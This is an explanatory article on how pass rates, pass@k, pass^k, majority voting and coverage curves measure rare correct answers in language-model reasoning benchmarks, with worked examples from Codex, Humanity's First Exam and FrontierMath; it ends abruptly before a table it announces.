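# What pass rates and pass@k reveal and hide about rare correct answers in tests of AI reasoning

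## Pass rates, pass@k and what each leaves out

Researchers test the reasoning of a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) by giving it a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and counting how many it gets right. The count can vary between runs because the same model can solve a problem on one try and fail on another. On hard mathematics and logic problems, a model may produce the correct answer on only one try out of ten or a hundred.

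Pass@1 averages over every try, so a rare correct answer barely changes the score. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k tries solves it, so a single correct answer counts as much as a perfect record. Both measures are widely used, and a reader who sees only one can misjudge the model. It is harder to tell whether a rare success reflects luck, a remembered answer, shaky skill or something that further training could strengthen. Making progress on that question is difficult without knowing exactly what the reported score measures.

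### Why answers vary between runs

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them, which is called sampling. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly sampling favours tokens with high scores. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives the probability of a token with score y at temperature T as e^(y/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens.

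Suppose a model is choosing between only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1. It picks the first 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5, and 62% at temperature 2. A single draw rarely matters, but a worked solution to a competition problem contains hundreds or thousands of them. An early one can commit the model to a proof by induction when the problem needs a different method, or introduce a sign error that the model never corrects.

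Temperature zero means always taking the highest-scoring token, but the same prompt often still gives different texts. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the make-up of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of numbers. Because the hardware rounds as it goes, a different order gives a very slightly different sum. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can swap them, and the texts diverge from that point. The company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, according to *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the values that models express. With software that makes each result independent of the batch, all 1,000 texts matched. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points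 out that the computation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch and still vary for users, who can't control which batch their requests join.

Even on a perfectly repeatable server, testing at temperature zero would be a different test from sampling at temperature 1. Suppose a problem's answer is a single token, and a model gives the correct token a probability of 40% and a wrong one 60%. At temperature 1 the model gets the problem right 40% of the time, but at temperature zero it always gets it wrong. On a problem with the percentages reversed, it goes from being right 60% of the time to always being right. The average over many problems can therefore move in either direction. Miller, whose warning *GYROval* quotes, advises against testing at temperature zero because it may just turn variation between runs into variation between problems.

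### Success probability and the average over problems

A run (called an "attempt", "sample" or "rollout" in other papers) is one independent try by a model at one problem, with no memory of other tries. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines the quantity on which all the measures depend, the success probability. For a fixed model, grader and harness (the software around the model, including its prompt, tools, and limits on tokens and time), this is the chance that a single run at a given problem ends in an answer the grader marks correct. The probability is usually unknown. Repeating the test produces new outcomes but doesn't change the probability, whereas a new prompt or a stricter grader can change it.

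These probabilities vary widely within one benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. On three example problems from the paper, a single run of Codex had a 0.9 chance of solving the first, 0.17 the second and 0.005 the third. Correct answers to the third problem were rare, at about one program in two hundred.

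*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) arranges the results of repeated runs in a grid, with one row per problem and one column per run. Each cell holds a 1 for a correct answer or a 0 for a wrong one. The pass rate, or pass@1, is the share of cells that hold a 1. It can be computed by averaging each row to estimate that problem's success probability, then averaging those estimates across problems.

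The second average loses most of the information. Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which three quarters of the tasks have a success probability of 0.2 and the remaining quarter 0.8, so the pass rate is 35%, although no task has a success probability of 35%. Reversing the proportions raises the pass rate to 65% without any change in the model. A pass rate therefore depends on both the model and the choice of problems, and it doesn't show how the success probabilities are spread around it.

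*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) says that researchers often report pass@1 alone, too often from a single run, and too rarely state how many runs they used. A single run can't show whether the model always solves a problem or just happened to solve it that time.

### Two models with the same pass rate

Suppose two models are tested on a benchmark of 100 problems. Model A always solves the same 10 problems and never solves the other 90. Model B solves each problem one time in ten.

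Models A and B both have a pass rate of exactly 10%. Their scores look similar after one run through the benchmark, since A always solves ten problems and B solves about ten, typically give or take three. A second run shows the difference. A solves the same ten problems again, while B solves about ten, of which on average only one is a problem it also solved the first time.

Two further measures, pass@k and pass^k, quantify that difference. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs on a problem is correct, averaged over problems. For a problem with success probability p, all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs are correct, which is p^k, again averaged over problems.

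Model A's scores don't change with k, so its pass@10 and pass^10 are both 10%. For model B, pass@10 is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and pass^10 is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. B therefore looks far stronger than A if we see only pass@10, but unable to solve anything if we see only pass^10.

Among all models with a 10% pass rate, A has the lowest pass@10 and B the highest, and the order is reversed for pass^10. This is because 1 − (1 − p)^k bends downwards as p grows, so for a given average p, its average across problems is largest when every problem has the same p. The curve p^k bends upwards, so its average is smallest in that case. Real models fall between A and B, and the pass rate doesn't show where.

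Two runs per problem are enough to recover some of this information. Pass@2 and pass^2 always add up to twice the pass rate (10% + 10% for A, 19% + 1% for B). Subtracting the square of the pass rate from pass^2 gives the variance of the success probabilities across problems, which is 0.09 for A and zero for B. Two runs per problem give only a rough estimate of this variance.

Suppose a model gets ten runs on each of 100 problems and solves one of the problems in only one run. That success is one of 1,000 runs, so it raises the pass rate by 0.1 percentage points, which would disappear in rounding on most leaderboards. It raises coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in the set of runs, by a full percentage point, as much as ten successes on that problem would.

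### Estimating pass@k from a set of runs

Pass@k comes from research on program writing. Programmers check code with unit tests, small automatic checks that a program either passes or fails. The measure made sense there because if a model writes ten programs and one passes the tests, the user can find that one and discard the rest. Kulal and colleagues applied the measure directly in 2019, generating k programs per problem and counting the problem as solved if any of them passed.

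Chen and colleagues made pass@k standard two years later. They wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 new programming problems, by hand, with an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one run each, and 70.2% at least once with 100 runs each. A model like A could never show such a jump, so Codex must have had a modest or small chance per run on a large part of HumanEval. Chen and colleagues explained that the higher figure is the score of someone who picks the best of the k programs with the unit tests already in hand. A student with ten different answers to a mathematics problem and no answer key has no such way to pick the right one.

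They also found that the best temperature depends on k. For a version of the model with 679 million parameters, pass@1 was highest at temperature 0.2 and pass@100 at 0.8. A higher temperature makes the runs more varied, so at least one is more likely to be correct even if the typical run gets worse. This makes pass@k scores measured at different temperatures hard to compare, including one model's pass@1 and pass@100 if the testers tuned the temperature separately for each.

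The direct method of Kulal and colleagues is noisy, because it squeezes the k runs on a problem into a single yes or no. Chen and colleagues instead made n = 200 runs per problem, more than k, and used all of them. Say that c of the n runs on a problem are correct. Now pick k of the n runs at random, without putting any back. There are C(n, k) possible picks, where C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. A pick contains no correct run only if all k come from the n − c failures, and C(n − c, k) picks are like that. The share of picks with at least one correct run is

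1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and this, averaged over problems, is the estimate of pass@k. If fewer than k runs failed, every pick must contain a success, the second term is zero and the estimate is 1.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test approaches the true value. Chen and colleagues prove this by summing over the binomial distribution, but a shorter argument also works. Any k different runs are independent, so the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^k. The fraction of all picks of k runs that contain only failures therefore has an expected value of (1 − p)^k, even though the picks overlap.

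If exactly one of a problem's n runs succeeds, C(n − 1, k) divided by C(n, k) equals (n − k)/n, so the pass@k estimate is k/n. This is the probability that a random pick of k runs includes the correct one. One success in ten runs therefore contributes 0.1 of a problem to pass@1, 0.5 to pass@5 and 1 to pass@10. One success in 200 runs, the rate expected on Codex's hardest example, contributes 0.005 of a problem to pass@1 and 0.5 to pass@100.

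When k = n, the estimate for a problem is 0 if no run is correct and 1 if at least one is. Pass@n is then the same as coverage, and a single lucky run moves a problem from unsolved to fully solved. The estimate is still correct on average, but for problems near the edge of the model's ability it depends heavily on chance.

Chen and colleagues show that pass@k comes out too low on average if the success probability in its definition is replaced by the estimate c/n, giving 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. Model B's true pass@10 is 65%, but with ten runs per problem this formula gives an average of about 49%. B happens to fail all ten runs on 35% of problems, which the formula scores as zero, and the problems where B succeeds more often than expected don't make up the loss. With fifty runs per problem, the average is still only about 62%. Model A's scores have no such error, since its c/n is always exactly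 0 or 1. The error is therefore largest for the kind of model whose successes are rare, and it makes scores rise with the number of runs even when the model stays the same.

Hariri and colleagues think researchers should stop using pass@k to rank models. They tested 11 models on four sets of contest mathematics problems, with 80 runs per problem, and measured how many runs it took for the ranking to settle. On problems from the HMMT contest, a ranking by average accuracy needed about 44 runs, and rankings by pass@k (with k of 2, 4 or 8) needed about 70. On the BrUMO contest, the figures were 27 and 49. On two years of the AIME, an American contest, the pass@k rankings often failed to settle. Rankings by pass@k are least stable when k is close to the number of runs.

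This comparison is limited because it treated the ranking by average accuracy at 80 runs as the correct one. Models A and B have the same average accuracy but very different pass@10 scores, so a ranking by pass@10 that separates them isn't wrong. The experiment is good evidence that pass@k is a noisy substitute for the pass rate, but weaker evidence against using pass@k to find out whether a model ever solves a problem, which the pass rate doesn't measure with any number of runs.

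### Every run, most runs, or enough runs

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which a model plays a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline. The best of eight conversations is no use to a customer, so pass^k measures how often all k runs succeed. Its estimator mirrors the one for pass@k. If c of n runs are correct, the fraction of k-run subsets in which every run is correct is C(c, k)/C(n, k). When only one run is correct, this is zero for any k of 2 or more, so a problem solved once gets the same score as one never solved.

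The shortcut fails here as well, but in the opposite direction, because (c/n)^k is too high on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which reports 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks, includes both estimates. For a task with 18 successes in 20 runs and k = 4, the shortcut gives 0.66 and the unbiased estimator 0.63. The overestimate is small for a reliable model.

Majority voting runs the model many times on one problem and submits the most common final answer. It needs an answer key only to grade that answer, not to choose it. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method and called it self-consistency. On arithmetic problems, voting over 40 runs per question beat a single temperature-zero answer for all four models in the study.

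An answer can win the vote with less than half of the votes, so a rare correct answer can still win. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) models each run as simply right or wrong and finds that, as the number of runs grows, the vote becomes almost certainly right if the success probability is above one half and almost certainly wrong if it is below. That holds if all the wrong runs agree with each other, but they may not. Model B is right one time in ten on every problem. If its wrong answers are so varied that none of them reaches 10%, then with enough runs the correct answer wins every vote and B scores 100%. If instead one common mistake accounts for 30% of the runs on each problem, B scores zero. Its pass rate, pass@k and pass^k are identical in the two cases, because they depend only on how often the model is right and not on what its wrong answers are.

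Papers name these metrics inconsistently. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "maj@k", which requires more than half of the runs to be correct, from "cons@k", which requires only that the correct answer be the most common. A problem with a success probability of 0.3 usually fails the first test but can easily pass the second.

Their own proposal, Cover@τ, drops the vote and measures the share of problems whose success probability is at least τ (tau), a threshold the tester picks. Cover@0.8, for example, is the share of problems that a model solves at least 80% of the time. Plotting Cover@τ for every threshold from 0 to 1 gives a curve, while the other measures each give one number. Model A's curve is flat at 10% for every threshold above zero, while Model B's stays at 100% up to a threshold of 0.1 and then drops to zero.

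Pass@1 and pass@k both summarize this curve. The pass rate (pass@1) is the unweighted area under it, which is 0.1 for both models. Pass@k is the area when each threshold τ is weighted by k(1 − τ)^(k−1), and this weight concentrates near zero as k grows. About 65% of the weight lies on thresholds below 0.1 at k = 10, and practically all of it does at k = 100. A pass@100 score therefore contains almost no information about whether a model solves a problem one time in ten or every time.

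Dragoi and colleagues applied the measure to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and to versions of it they had trained further by rewarding correct answers. On five kinds of mathematics problem from a benchmark called OMEGA, two of the training methods, GRPO and GSPO, gave nearly equal pass rates of 17.9% and 18.0%. At a threshold of 0.2, the GRPO model covered more problems, 22.7% against 20.3%. At 0.8, the GSPO model led by 15.4% to 12.0%. This is a real but milder example of the difference between models A and B, since the GRPO model solved more problems at least occasionally while the GSPO model solved more of them reliably.

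Testers don't know the true success probabilities that Cover@τ depends on, so they must estimate them with c/n. With few runs, these estimates blur the curve. If testers run model B ten times per problem, about 26% of the problems will show two or more successes, so Cover@0.2 comes out near 26% when its true value is zero. Cover@0.1 comes out near 65% when its true value is 100%, because with ten runs it is the same as coverage. Dragoi and colleagues do specify a sufficiently large number of runs, but eight or ten are too few to estimate Cover@τ reliably.

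The table compares the measures for the two models. Its last column shows the credit, in problems, that each measure gives for a problem a model solves once in ten runs.

| Measure | Question | Model A | Model B | Credit for one success in ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass rate (pass@1) | How often is a single run correct? | 10% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Pass@10 | How often does at least one run in ten succeed? | 10% | 65% | 1 |
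| Pass^10 | How often do ten runs out of ten succeed? | 10% | practically 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote, many runs | How often is the most common answer correct? | 10% | 0 to 100%, depending on the wrong answers | 0, barring ties |
| Cover@0.5 | How many problems does the model solve at least half the time? | 10% | 0 | 0 |

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published a benchmark that measures the gap between solving a task once and solving it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses easy tasks on which failures are rare, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, listing the colours of certain letters in a neon sign, and following a simple rule for rearranging symbols.

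The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the task the same. The team kept a family only if at least three out of four people solved the seed without tools. Individual people answered the remaining seeds correctly 90.8% of the time. Then 18 models answered every prompt six times without search or code, and another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked the answers against a reference.

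Kelly and colleagues report pass@4 and pass^4 for whole families as well as for single prompts. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of 16 runs succeeds, with four runs on each of the four prompts. Family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 succeed. Both use the estimators derived above, with n = 6, combined across the four prompts by multiplication. With so few runs, a single failure can lower pass^4 sharply. A prompt with five correct runs out of six has a pass^4 of C(5, 4)/C(6, 4), or one third, so one failure among a family's 24 runs lowers its family pass^4 from 1 to one third.

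The top five models had pass rates of 96% to 98% and a family pass@4 of 100%. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Further down the list, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on pass rate and by 29.4 points on family pass^4. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the last of the 18 models, had a family pass^4 of 18.6%, but its family pass@4 was 98.8%, almost the same as that of the top five.

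Compounding explains part of this, but the figures also show how the failures were spread across prompts. Gemini 4 Neon had a pass rate of 96.8%. If every run on every prompt had carried the same 3.2% risk of failure, as in a more reliable version of model B, it would have passed 16 runs in a row 59% of the time. Its family pass^4 was 85.8%, so its failures must have been concentrated on a small number of prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra looks even more like model A. It scored 97.9% on pass@4 and 97.5% on pass^4 for single prompts, so it either passed all four runs or failed all four on nearly every prompt. GPT-6.2 Sol had a slightly higher pass@4 (98.4%) and a lower pass^4 (95.8%), which would rank it above Astra on the first measure and below it on the second, although both differences are within the margins of error.

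Kelly and colleagues read too much into near-perfect family pass@4, a very lenient measure, when they conclude that leading models rarely fail elementary tasks for lack of the underlying capability. A model that always solves three prompts in a family and never solves the fourth has a family pass@4 of 100% and a family pass^4 of zero, even though its results don't vary between runs. Something similar happens in practice. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and the other half came from prompts that it sometimes got right.

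A better argument in the paper is that the four prompts in a family call for the same skill, yet failing one only weakly predicted failing the others. Among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one prompt. A model without the skill should have failed the other prompts too. But in one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, in 78 out of 108 runs, while the other three prompts had only 11 failures in total. That variant evidently wasn't equivalent to the others for the models, although the people who wrote it had judged it to be.

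The failure rates describe known weak spots and would be lower on everyday questions, because a seed entered the benchmark only if at least one of five models failed it during authoring, and a variant only if at least one of seven did. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so the selection could not have targeted those 16 in particular. Wrong answers made up 95% of the failures, and most of the others were refusals or answers cut off by a length limit. Refusals alone lowered the family pass^4 of Claude Opus 5.5 from 67.4% to 63.0%, because that measure requires 16 successes in a row and counts a refusal the same as a wrong answer.

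## How the share of solved problems grows with more attempts

Pass@k never falls as the number of runs grows, but how fast it rises depends on how the success probabilities vary from problem to problem. A model with a small chance of solving every problem will eventually solve them all, while a model with no chance on half of them will never exceed 50%. Testers can usually run only a few dozen attempts per problem, and over that range the two models can look the same.

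### From success probabilities to a curve

The expected share of problems still unsolved after k runs is the average of (1 − p)^k over the benchmark, so

pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − p)^k

Each problem's chance of remaining unsolved shrinks exponentially with the number of runs, and it shrinks faster when p is higher. After 1,000 runs, a problem with p = 1/100 has a 0.004% chance of remaining unsolved. For p = 1/1,000 the chance is 37%, and for p = 1/100,000 it is 99%. As a rule of thumb, k runs solve the problems with p well above 1/k and miss those with p well below it. Going from 1,000 runs to 10,000 therefore mostly adds problems with p between about 1/1,000 and 1/10,000. If the benchmark has no problems in that range, the curve stays flat.

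Researchers often describe the spread of success probabilities p across problems with a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), where the positive numbers α and β set the shape, and its average is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, problems cluster near p = 0.

The simplest case is α = β = 1, where every success probability is equally common. The average of (1 − p)^k is then its integral over p from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). Nine runs leave 10% of the problems unsolved, and 99 runs leave 1%. If every problem had p = 0.5 instead, the pass rate would be the same, but nine runs would leave only 0.2% unsolved.

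In the general case, multiplying the Beta density by (1 − p)^k gives p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β+k−1), which has the same Beta shape with β + k in place of β. The expected share of unsolved problems is therefore B(α, β + k)/B(α, β), where B(α, β) is the area under the curve p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). For large k, this ratio approaches a constant times k^(−α). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) and *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) both derive this result. It is a power law, so each doubling of k multiplies the unsolved share by the same factor, 2^(−α). β affects only the constant.

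Suppose model C's success probabilities across problems follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.25 and β = 2.25. Its pass rate is 10%, the same as that of model B, which has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any run. Model B leaves 35% of the problems unsolved after 10 runs and 0.003% after 100. Model C leaves 63% unsolved after 10 runs, 37% after 100, 21% after 1,000 and 12% after 10,000. With α = 0.25, halving the unsolved share takes 16 times as many runs.

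Model C still solves everything eventually. Now suppose that a share z of the problems has p = 0. Those problems stay unsolved however many runs the testers make, so

pass@k = (1 − z) × (1 − average of (1 − p)^k over the other problems)

Bay and Yearick prove that pass@k keeps rising as long as some problem has a p, the chance of being solved in one attempt, strictly between 0 and 1. Its limit is 1 − z, where z is the share of problems with p = 0. Model A, which always solves the same tenth of the problems and never the rest, has z = 0.9 and reaches its ceiling of 10% on the first run. If p follows a Beta distribution across the problems where it is above 0, the distance between pass@k and its ceiling shrinks as a power law.

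### Ten thousand runs per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured these curves over a much wider range than most earlier work in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They made up to 10,000 runs per problem on school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming, and up to 250 on real software bugs. Coverage kept rising almost everywhere. On 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% coverage with 100 runs to 98.4% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, a model tiny even by 2024 standards, rose from 0.27% with one run to 57% with 10,000. On software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one run to 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with one run.

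Coverage does not always keep growing with more attempts. No Pythia model solved any competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts, which Brown and colleagues attributed to a lack of code in the training data. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of 128 grade-school math problems, and the answer key was wrong for that one. Coverage can therefore flatten because of the model or the benchmark, and the curve looks the same in both cases.

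Brown and colleagues found that many of their curves roughly followed the formula

−log(coverage) = a × k^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants fitted to each model and benchmark. When coverage is close to 100%, −log(coverage) is almost equal to the unsolved share, so this is nearly the power law derived above. At low coverage the two differ. With the constants that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted for Pythia-160M on MATH (a = 6.59, b = 0.28), the formula gives 0.14% with one run, 16% with 100 and 61% with 10,000. The measured values at the two ends were 0.27% and 57%, so the formula is a decent summary across four orders of magnitude but not an exact law. Other curves fitted worse, most visibly that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs.

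The formula can't represent a ceiling below 100%, because k^(−b) tends to zero as k grows, which makes coverage tend to 100%. A good fit up to 10,000 runs is evidence about coverage in that range, but not independent evidence that the model would solve every problem with more runs.

Models from one family also had curves of nearly the same shape when plotted against the logarithm of k, only shifted sideways. This may be because a stronger model is r times as likely as a weaker one to solve each hard problem on a given run. Then e^(−rpk) replaces e^(−pk), and k runs of the stronger model solve about as many problems as r × k runs of the weaker one, which shifts the curve by a constant distance on a logarithmic axis.

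### Why the growth is so steady

Schaeffer and colleagues started from an apparent contradiction. On any single problem, the chance of failure falls exponentially with k, yet the benchmark as a whole follows a much slower power law. They confirmed the exponential fall for individual problems in Brown and colleagues' Pythia data and for individual requests in records of repeated jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries many versions of a harmful request until a model complies.

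The share of solved problems grows steadily because there are problems at every level of difficulty. If a benchmark has four equal groups of problems, on which a model has success probabilities of 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and 1/10,000, pass@k is 3% with one run, 19% with 10, 43% with 100, 68% with 1,000 and 91% with 10,000. Each tenfold increase from 10 runs onwards adds about 24 points, because the model becomes likely to solve roughly one more group. By 100 runs, it has solved almost all the problems in the first group, so further growth comes from problems that it almost always fails on a single run.

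Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, for large k, −log(pass@k) falls in proportion to k^(−b) if the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The easier problems don't affect the exponent. In model C, for example, 23% of the problems have a success probability below 1/1,000 and 13% have one below 1/10,000, which is close to the 21% and 12% that remain unsolved after 1,000 and 10,000 runs.

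The fitted exponents for the Pythia models on MATH rose with model size, from 0.19 for the smallest to 0.37 for the largest. Halving −log(pass@k) therefore takes about 36 times as many attempts for the smallest model and 6.5 times as many for the largest.

The theory also explains one exception, a small Llama 3 model that attackers broke much faster than any power law would allow. Every harmful request succeeded against it within the available number of attempts, so there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the curve. The four-group benchmark would behave the same way beyond 10,000 runs, when only the last group is left and its failure rate falls exponentially.

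Schaeffer and colleagues guess that benchmarks have this spread of difficulty because designers deliberately include problems from easy to hard, and because researchers are more likely to write about curves that form a clean pattern. If so, the power law describes how people build and choose benchmarks at least as much as language models themselves, and a benchmark of only research problems might not follow it.

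The shape of the curve alone doesn't identify its cause. In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) fitted Brown and colleagues' results with a Beta distribution multiplied by a ceiling factor, and found exponents around 0.35. Levi then obtained fits of similar quality at large k by giving every problem the same failure probability and assuming that the runs were correlated, so that each extra run counted for less than the one before. Varying difficulty is the better explanation for runs that start afresh, because such runs are independent by design, and Bay and Yearick found the dependence between runs on the same problem to be close to zero in the released test logs they examined.

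### Predicting many runs from a few

The standard estimator of pass@k needs at least k runs on every problem. Estimating pass@1,000 on a benchmark of 300 problems would take 300,000 runs, so researchers try to predict it from fewer. They usually estimate pass@k for small k, plot −log(pass@k) against k on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line to the points and extend it to larger k. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain that these predictions are often inaccurate because ordinary regression treats the points as independent and equally reliable. The points aren't independent, since they all come from the same runs, and some are noisier than others.

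A deeper problem is that a power law may not appear until k is large. Suppose the unsolved share is 0.5/k + 0.05/k^0.1. It falls from 55% with one run to 9% with ten, almost entirely because the first term shrinks. Extending a straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes gives a predicted unsolved share of 0.04% after 10,000 runs. The true figure is 2%, because the second term shrinks much more slowly and by then makes up almost all of the unsolved share.

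Kazdan and colleagues fit the distribution of problem difficulty rather than the pass@k curve itself. They assume that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, find the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely, and compute pass@k from the result. For model C with ten runs per problem, the typical outcome would be no success on 63% of the problems, one success on 14% and two on 8%. A naive estimate that sets p to the observed success rate would treat the 63% as impossible, so its pass@k could never exceed 37%. The Beta fit uses the problems with one, two or more successes to estimate how many of the unsolved ones have a small but nonzero p.

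The other change is to distribute the runs unevenly. Each new run goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the problem with the fewest attempts. This makes sense because pass@k at large k depends on the hardest problems, and distinguishing p = 0.25 from p = 0.75 adds almost nothing to the estimate.

They tested the method on 100 to 200 problems from each of three sets (MATH, competitive programming and harmful requests), using 10,000 recorded runs per problem to establish the true pass rates. In the main comparison, each method used 10,000 runs in total, or roughly 50 to 100 per problem. Their predictions were closest to the true rates across models and datasets. Straight-line extrapolation sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%, and an earlier method from Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorted observed success rates into bins, gave predictions that were too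 low at large k.

Jiang, Fang and Yu later reused the approach in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), in a system that predicts from the text of a MATH question whether a model will answer it correctly within a token limit. Two questions with the same predicted chance can still differ in true difficulty, and ignoring this makes the predicted pass@k too high. Accounting for these differences with a Beta distribution brought the predictions closer to the measured values, though only for up to ten attempts per question.

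Neither result helps much in determining whether the share of solved problems has a ceiling below 100%. Kazdan and colleagues assume that every problem's success probability p lies strictly between 0 and 1, so their predicted curve always approaches 100%. The assumption also matters for how they distribute the runs. By their own formula, the ideal number of runs is greatest for problems with p near 1/(2k) and falls to zero at p = 0. But their practical rule can't distinguish a very small p from zero, so once every other problem has a success, it would assign all the remaining runs to the impossible ones. They also note that 10,000 runs per problem can't resolve success probabilities below about one in 10,000, and telling a ceiling from slow growth depends on probabilities that small.

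### Epoch AI's 32 runs of GPT-5

In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI looked for a limit to coverage on much harder problems. Its FrontierMath benchmark consists of original, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours. The answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions, so a model has almost no chance of guessing them. At the time, the best single-run score was 29% on the main set's 290 private problems. If coverage grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of runs, as some earlier results suggested, enough runs would solve the whole benchmark.

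Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the problems, with ten times Epoch's usual token limit so that long solutions wouldn't be cut off. Because of a software bug, the model ran on its medium reasoning setting instead of the high one Epoch had intended. Epoch also had results from 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web. The table gives gains in percentage points per doubling of the number of runs.

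| Runs | GPT-5 pass@k | Gain | ChatGPT Agent pass@k | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

The gains shrank with each doubling of attempts for both systems, whereas logarithmic growth would have kept them constant. Epoch AI also picked ten problems at random from those that no model had ever solved and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each. All 1,000 runs failed. Epoch concluded that 100 more attempts per problem would not let GPT-5 solve many more problems. That is a fair conclusion, but ten problems are too few to rule out that it would solve a small number.

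Epoch then pooled all 127 of its runs, from GPT-5, ChatGPT Agent and other models. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. The models mostly solved the same problems. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that no other group of runs had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it can search the web and some FrontierMath problems depend on obscure published results.

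Epoch AI estimated the ceiling of 70% by adding expected future gains to the 57%. It found that the gain from doubling the number of attempts fell by about one point each time. If that continued, GPT-5 would gain about 0.5 more points, and ChatGPT Agent would gain 3, 2 and then 1, or 6 in total. Epoch assumed that all these gains would come from problems no model had solved yet, which brought the total to 64% after rounding. It had no comparable series for the other models, so it assumed that together they would add as much as ChatGPT Agent, which gave 70%.

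Some of the remaining 30% might have been unsolvable because the problem or its answer key was wrong. Epoch had originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath problems had errors, and it allowed 10% to be safe. This left 20% of the benchmark as sound problems that were probably out of reach. The allowance was far too small. In June 2026, Epoch released a revision that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

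Epoch described its assumptions as conservative. That is true of the assumption about overlap, since models that mostly solve the same problems are unlikely to make entirely separate gains, but not of the one about shrinking gains. Subtracting one point from the gain at each doubling makes growth stop after a few more doublings, whereas under a Beta distribution with a ceiling, each gain is eventually a fixed fraction of the one before. ChatGPT Agent's gains fit that pattern at least as well, because each was about five sixths of the last. Continuing that pattern adds 20 points instead of 6 and puts ChatGPT Agent alone at 69%. The same method gives GPT-5 about 4 more points, for a ceiling near 50%, which agrees with Epoch's round figure for that model. The 70% estimate for all models together therefore depends heavily on how one extends a series of four numbers.

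### A ceiling or very slow growth

Epoch AI acknowledged that the flattening curve could also mean GPT-5's coverage keeps growing without limit, but extremely slowly, for example in proportion to the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of runs. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so growth at that rate can't continue forever. The disagreement is therefore about whether the limit is 100% or lower, and the GPT-5 results allow a fairly sharp test of how much 32 runs can settle.

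If half of the problems have p = 0 and the success probabilities of the other half follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 0.353, pass@k matches all six of GPT-5's results to within a percentage point. A single Beta distribution over all the problems fits less well; if it matches the results at 1 and 32 runs, it is about two points too low at 4 and 8. The flattening is thus good evidence that the problems fall into two groups, those GPT-5 sometimes solves and those it practically never solves.

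It isn't evidence that the second group has p = 0. The table shows what happens if each problem in that group has p = 1/10,000 instead.

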